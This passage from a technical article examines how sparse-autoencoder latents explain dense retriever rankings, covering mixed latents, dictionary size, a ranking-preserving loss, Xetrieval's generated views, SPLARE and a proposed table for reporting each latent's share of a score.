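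Suppose a query about health in general has the embedding $\mathbf{h}$ and activates only the health latent. Its dot product with the flu page is 1, but the two texts share no latent, so a list of shared latents would be empty. The whole score is a cross term between the health latent and the flu latent, $1\times1.41\times0.71=1$. The calculation $v_j\,(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)$ splits only the document into latents and attributes the whole score to the flu latent, so it is the safer method for a large dictionary.

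*A is for Absorption* reports higher absorption rates in wider or sparser dictionaries. This makes sense, because saving one active latent matters more when only a few can be active. Combining a small $k$ with a very large dictionary is therefore likely to leave gaps in the broad latents, even though it seems the obvious way to get specific labels.

There may be no single right dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough dictionary yields a complete list of features that can't be divided further. They combined dictionaries of different sizes, a technique they call stitching, and found that smaller ones are incomplete. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and found that latents in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of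 latents from a smaller one. In a retriever, a latent for "flu vaccination" might turn out to be a combination of "influenza" and "vaccines". The two dictionaries would then give different explanations of the same score, though neither would be wrong.

Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size to suit the task. For explanations of ranking, a practical approach is to base the size on how similar the two compared documents are. A latent for health is specific enough to explain why a flu page ranks above a film-awards page, but explaining why one flu page ranks above another requires narrower latents.

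The collection also limits how large a dictionary is useful. At small values of $k$, Joh and Yu often found fewer valid labels as they enlarged the dictionary on newsgroup posts and Reuters news, but more on scientific abstracts. They suggest that extra latents help only if the texts contain enough stable distinctions. MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages probably support far more than 24,576 latents. Kang and colleagues' dictionary for BGE, also trained on MS MARCO, has latents numbered as high as 194,488, so it is about eight times as large. Yet its published labels include "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", so size alone did not separate tennis courts from courts of law, at least in the labels.

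### A loss that preserves the ranking

Reconstruction error treats all parts of an embedding alike, whether or not they affect a ranking. Kang and colleagues therefore added a term that compares the scores before and after rebuilding. For each query $q$ they took a set $D_q$ of 16 relevant documents and turned their scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(d\mid q)=\frac{e^{s(q,d)}}{\sum_{d'\in D_q} e^{s(q,d')}}, \qquad L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_q\sum_{d\in D_q} P(d\mid q)\,\log\frac{P(d\mid q)}{\hat P(d\mid q)}$$

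Here $\hat P$ is the same share computed from the rebuilt query and documents. The second formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows the more they differ. Training minimises this term together with the squared reconstruction error.

In the earlier example of hedging, the retriever scored a health page at 1.0 and an entertainment page at 0.6 for a health query, but a single mixed latent gave both pages 0.73. If $D_q$ contains only these two pages, the original shares are 0.60 and 0.40, the rebuilt shares are 0.50 and 0.50, and the loss for this query is about 0.02. Separate latents for the two topics would reduce the loss to zero, so the term penalizes mixing in this case.

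However, the term is computed only over the documents in $D_q$. A health query's 16 relevant documents will rarely include a page about film awards. If all 16 are health pages that score 1.0 originally and 0.73 after rebuilding, each page's share is 1/16 in both cases, so the loss is zero. The term therefore mainly preserves distinctions between documents on the same subject. To make it counter mixed latents, one could add random documents to $D_q$, or pages that activate the same latents as the query but cover another topic.

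With the term, BGE embeddings rebuilt at $k=128$ kept 96% of their original mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, and shared latents alone ranked passages much better than without it. On other search tasks, the rebuilt embeddings kept 92% of the original score at $k=128$ but only 69% at $k=32$, so a small $k$ still hurts search with the term. The term also requires queries with known relevant documents, which a team searching private records may not have.

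Kang and colleagues did not measure whether the new term makes latents less mixed, and their labels are a poor guide to whether it does. Some of their keyword lists, such as "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", seem to describe the labelling method rather than the texts. A latent labelled "stimuli, patterns, response, signals, activation" is among the most active for three of their four sample queries, those about eyeglasses, eucalyptus and children's coughs. This latent could be mixed, vague or just mislabelled.

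### Extra views of the document

Xetrieval, the method of Cai and colleagues, adds three vectors, called views, meant to make explicit the information that is only implicit in a document's embedding.

They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 read 11,796 StackExchange documents and write three texts about each one: a summary, a description of its purpose, and up to 20 questions with answers. The retriever turned each text into an embedding. For each type of text $t$, Cai and colleagues then trained a small network to predict that embedding, $\mathbf{x}^{(t)}$, from the document's own embedding $\mathbf{x}$:

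$$P_t(\mathbf{x}) = \text{norm}\big(A_{2,t}\tanh(A_{1,t}\,\mathbf{x})\big), \qquad L_t = \lVert P_t(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{x}^{(t)}\rVert^2$$

The learned matrices $A_{1,t}$ and $A_{2,t}$ pass the embedding through 512 hidden units, and "norm" scales the output to length 1. Training takes one or two minutes per view. A new document then needs no generated text, because the three networks compute its views from its embedding.

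The sparse autoencoder trains on queries, documents and generated texts together. An explanation lists every latent that is active on both the query and at least one of the document's four vectors (its original embedding and three predicted views).

The labels of Xetrieval's latents get higher detection scores than those of a plain sparse autoencoder, though Cai and colleagues give no figure for the gain. Reconstruction error is also lower at every value of $k$ from 16 to 512. Part of the improvement could come from more training data, since the three texts generated for each of 84,860 documents add about 255,000 embeddings that the plain version was not trained on. Training the plain version on as many additional ordinary documents would show how much the generated texts themselves contribute.

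A more basic problem is that the explanation may not describe the original embedding. The retriever scores a document by the cosine between the query embedding and the document's original embedding, without using the views. In the four published examples, Xetrieval lists 13 shared latents. Seven of them are inactive on the document's original embedding and appear only in the views, as the latent for surplus value did in the example about Marx.

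This can reasonably be defended, because each view is a function of the original embedding and so can't add facts about the passage that the embedding lacks. An inactive latent may also still have a component in the embedding that was too small to pass the TopK limit. Erasing Xetrieval's shared latents from original embeddings also lowered the scores, as described in the previous section. But the networks also learned what DeepSeek-V3 tends to write about similar documents. If embeddings of economics passages often go with summaries that mention profit, a view can activate a latent for profit even if the retriever didn't use profit in this match.

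When Cai and colleagues added the query's similarity to the three views to the ordinary score, average search quality (NDCG@10, out of 100) rose from 61.5 to 64.2 for the retriever e5-large and from 38.3 to 51.2 for Snowflake. This suggests that the views bring out information that the original score uses differently or hardly at all. A latent found only in a view may therefore be a good reason to rank the document highly without explaining why the retriever originally ranked it where it did.

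Cai and colleagues' tables mark which latents are active on the original embedding, and any explanation based on views should do the same. For a latent found only in a view, the tester can compute $\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\big)(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{w})$ from the original embeddings. If the result is close to zero, the latent belongs in a description of the document but not in an explanation of its score. The published erasure experiment does not show how many view-only latents would have a result that isn't close to zero.

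### Searching with latents directly

Another approach is to rank documents by their latents, which leaves no hidden score to explain. Park and colleagues did this with the SimLM dictionary. Their best version reached an MRR@10 of 0.368, compared with 0.411 for SimLM, and its index was 1.27 GB instead of 26 GB.

Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, went further and trained the retriever itself around a set of latents. Their system, SPLARE, runs a text through the first 26 layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. An existing sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents then computes activations for every token. If $z_{ij}$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ before any negative value is set to zero, the weight of the latent for the whole text and the resulting score are

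$$u_j = \max_i\,\log\big(1+\text{ReLU}(z_{ij})\big), \qquad s(q,d)=\sum_j u_j^{(q)}\,u_j^{(d)}$$

The logarithm reduces the influence of very strong activations, and the maximum keeps only each latent's strongest activation across tokens. During training, Formal and colleagues adjusted the language model and left the sparse autoencoder unchanged. At search time, they kept at most 40 latents per query and 400 per document.

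The score is therefore a sum of at most 40 products, with no cross terms and no reconstruction error, so each latent's share of it is exact. The latents' labels can still be vague or wrong. In a published example, SPLARE ranks a correct passage on the British Indian Army fourth for a Tamil query about how many Indians died under British rule, and ten latents account for 65% of the score. Some of their labels fit well, such as "references to military casualties and losses" (6.5%). But the latent with the largest share (10.5%) is labelled "elements related to historical or cultural contexts", which is vague, and another (4.4%) is labelled "references to corporate structure and business dynamics", which looks wrong.

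The labels also need to be tested again, because they describe how the latents behaved in the original language model. Formal and colleagues kept the sparse autoencoder fixed, partly to preserve the meaning of its latents, but the adjusted language model feeds it different vectors, so a latent may fire on texts that its old label doesn't cover. These errors could be easier to spot than with a passage embedding, because each weight comes from a single token and an explanation could show the reader that token and its sentence. The reader would quickly notice if a latent labelled "health" had fired on an actor's name.

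Vague latents seem to affect SPLARE's search quality too. Formal and colleagues compared it with a counterpart that uses the language model's vocabulary instead of latents. When both were trained only on English data, SPLARE scored higher on multilingual search (56.3 against 54.3) but lower on computer code (55.1 against 57.3). In the code searches where SPLARE did worse, they found its most active latents were overly generic. They suggest training a sparse autoencoder on code.

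Shortening the explanations lowers search quality here as well. The final multilingual version of SPLARE scores 62.3 on multilingual search with its usual limits on latents, 63.8 without them, and 56.0 with only 10 latents per query and 100 per document. The strongest dense retriever in Formal and colleagues' comparison, Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, scores 70.9. SPLARE also can't explain the rankings of a retriever that is already in use, so switching to it wouldn't help a company that must account for SimLM's past results.

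Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, also take latents from inside a language model, but they train no retriever. Llama 3.3 70B processes each text, and a sparse autoencoder computes the activations of 65,536 latents from one of the model's inner layers. They keep each latent's highest activation over all the tokens. To find texts with a certain property, such as a sarcastic tone, a user selects the latents whose labels match it and ranks the texts by those latents alone. On such searches, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives they tested.

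Computing latents for individual tokens avoids one cause of mixed latents, the merging of several topics into one vector. In a news roundup that covers a clinic, a storm and a television series, the latents for each topic activate on separate tokens. But the latents' labels can still be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues reused existing labels, and in one experiment they rewrote those of the top 200 latents in case they were bad. Their latents also describe how Llama represents a text, which may differ from what a particular retriever encodes about it.

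### Reporting what a latent covers

None of these changes guarantees clean latents, and someone explaining a ranking often can't replace the retriever or the dictionary. They can always improve their reporting, though, which mainly requires extra labelling calls for the latents that appear in an explanation.

A mixed latent should have one label for each cluster of its activating passages, along with each cluster's share of those passages, measured over the whole activation range. The explanation should also mark the latent as mixed and name the clusters that the query and the document fall into. If those clusters differ, the shared latent is not evidence of a shared subject. For a vague latent, the explanation should include the firing rate, such as "active on one passage in six", because this shows more clearly than the label that the latent is vague.

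The explanation should also list each latent's contribution in score points, next to its contribution for a competing document. Score points are safer than percentages because parts of the score can be negative. The part of the score that no latent covers should have its own line, even when it is small, because positive and negative errors can cancel out.

In the flu example, latent A fires on health, climate and entertainment, latent B fires on influenza, and their directions have a dot product of 0.2. Suppose the retriever's own scores, leaving out the part that is the same for every document, are 0.50 for the film-awards page and 0.46 for the vaccine page. Suppose also that latent A's activating passages are 40% about health, 35% about climate and 25% about entertainment. The contributions $v_j\,(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)$ then give this table:

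| Part of the score | Film-awards page | Vaccine page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A, **mixed**: health 40%, climate 35%, entertainment 25% | 0.52 | 0.17 | +0.35 |
| Latent B: influenza | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Not covered by any latent | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Retriever's score | 0.50 | 0.46 | +0.04 |

An explanation in words could read as follows:

> The film-awards page ranks above the vaccine page by 0.04 points, mainly because a mixed latent favours it by 0.35. The query activates this latent because the query is about health, while the awards page activates it because the page is about entertainment, so the overlap does not show that the awards page has medical content. A latent for influenza favours the vaccine page by 0.25, and parts of the embeddings that no latent describes favour it by another 0.06.

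This is less satisfying than "both texts are about health", but a reader can act on it. The ranking is probably a mistake, and a reader can look for the cause in the direction of latent A. The last line of the table shows that the uncovered part is larger than the final gap between the pages, so a slightly different dictionary could predict the opposite order.

If most of the difference between two documents comes from mixed latents, vague latents and the uncovered part, it would be more honest to report that the dictionary can't explain the ranking. It's not yet clear how readers would respond to such reports. Park and colleagues' ranking task would be a good way to test this. One group of students would see the usual single labels, and another would see the shares, the marks and the uncovered part. The test should include pairs in which a mixed latent favours the wrong document, because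 a single label is most likely to mislead there.
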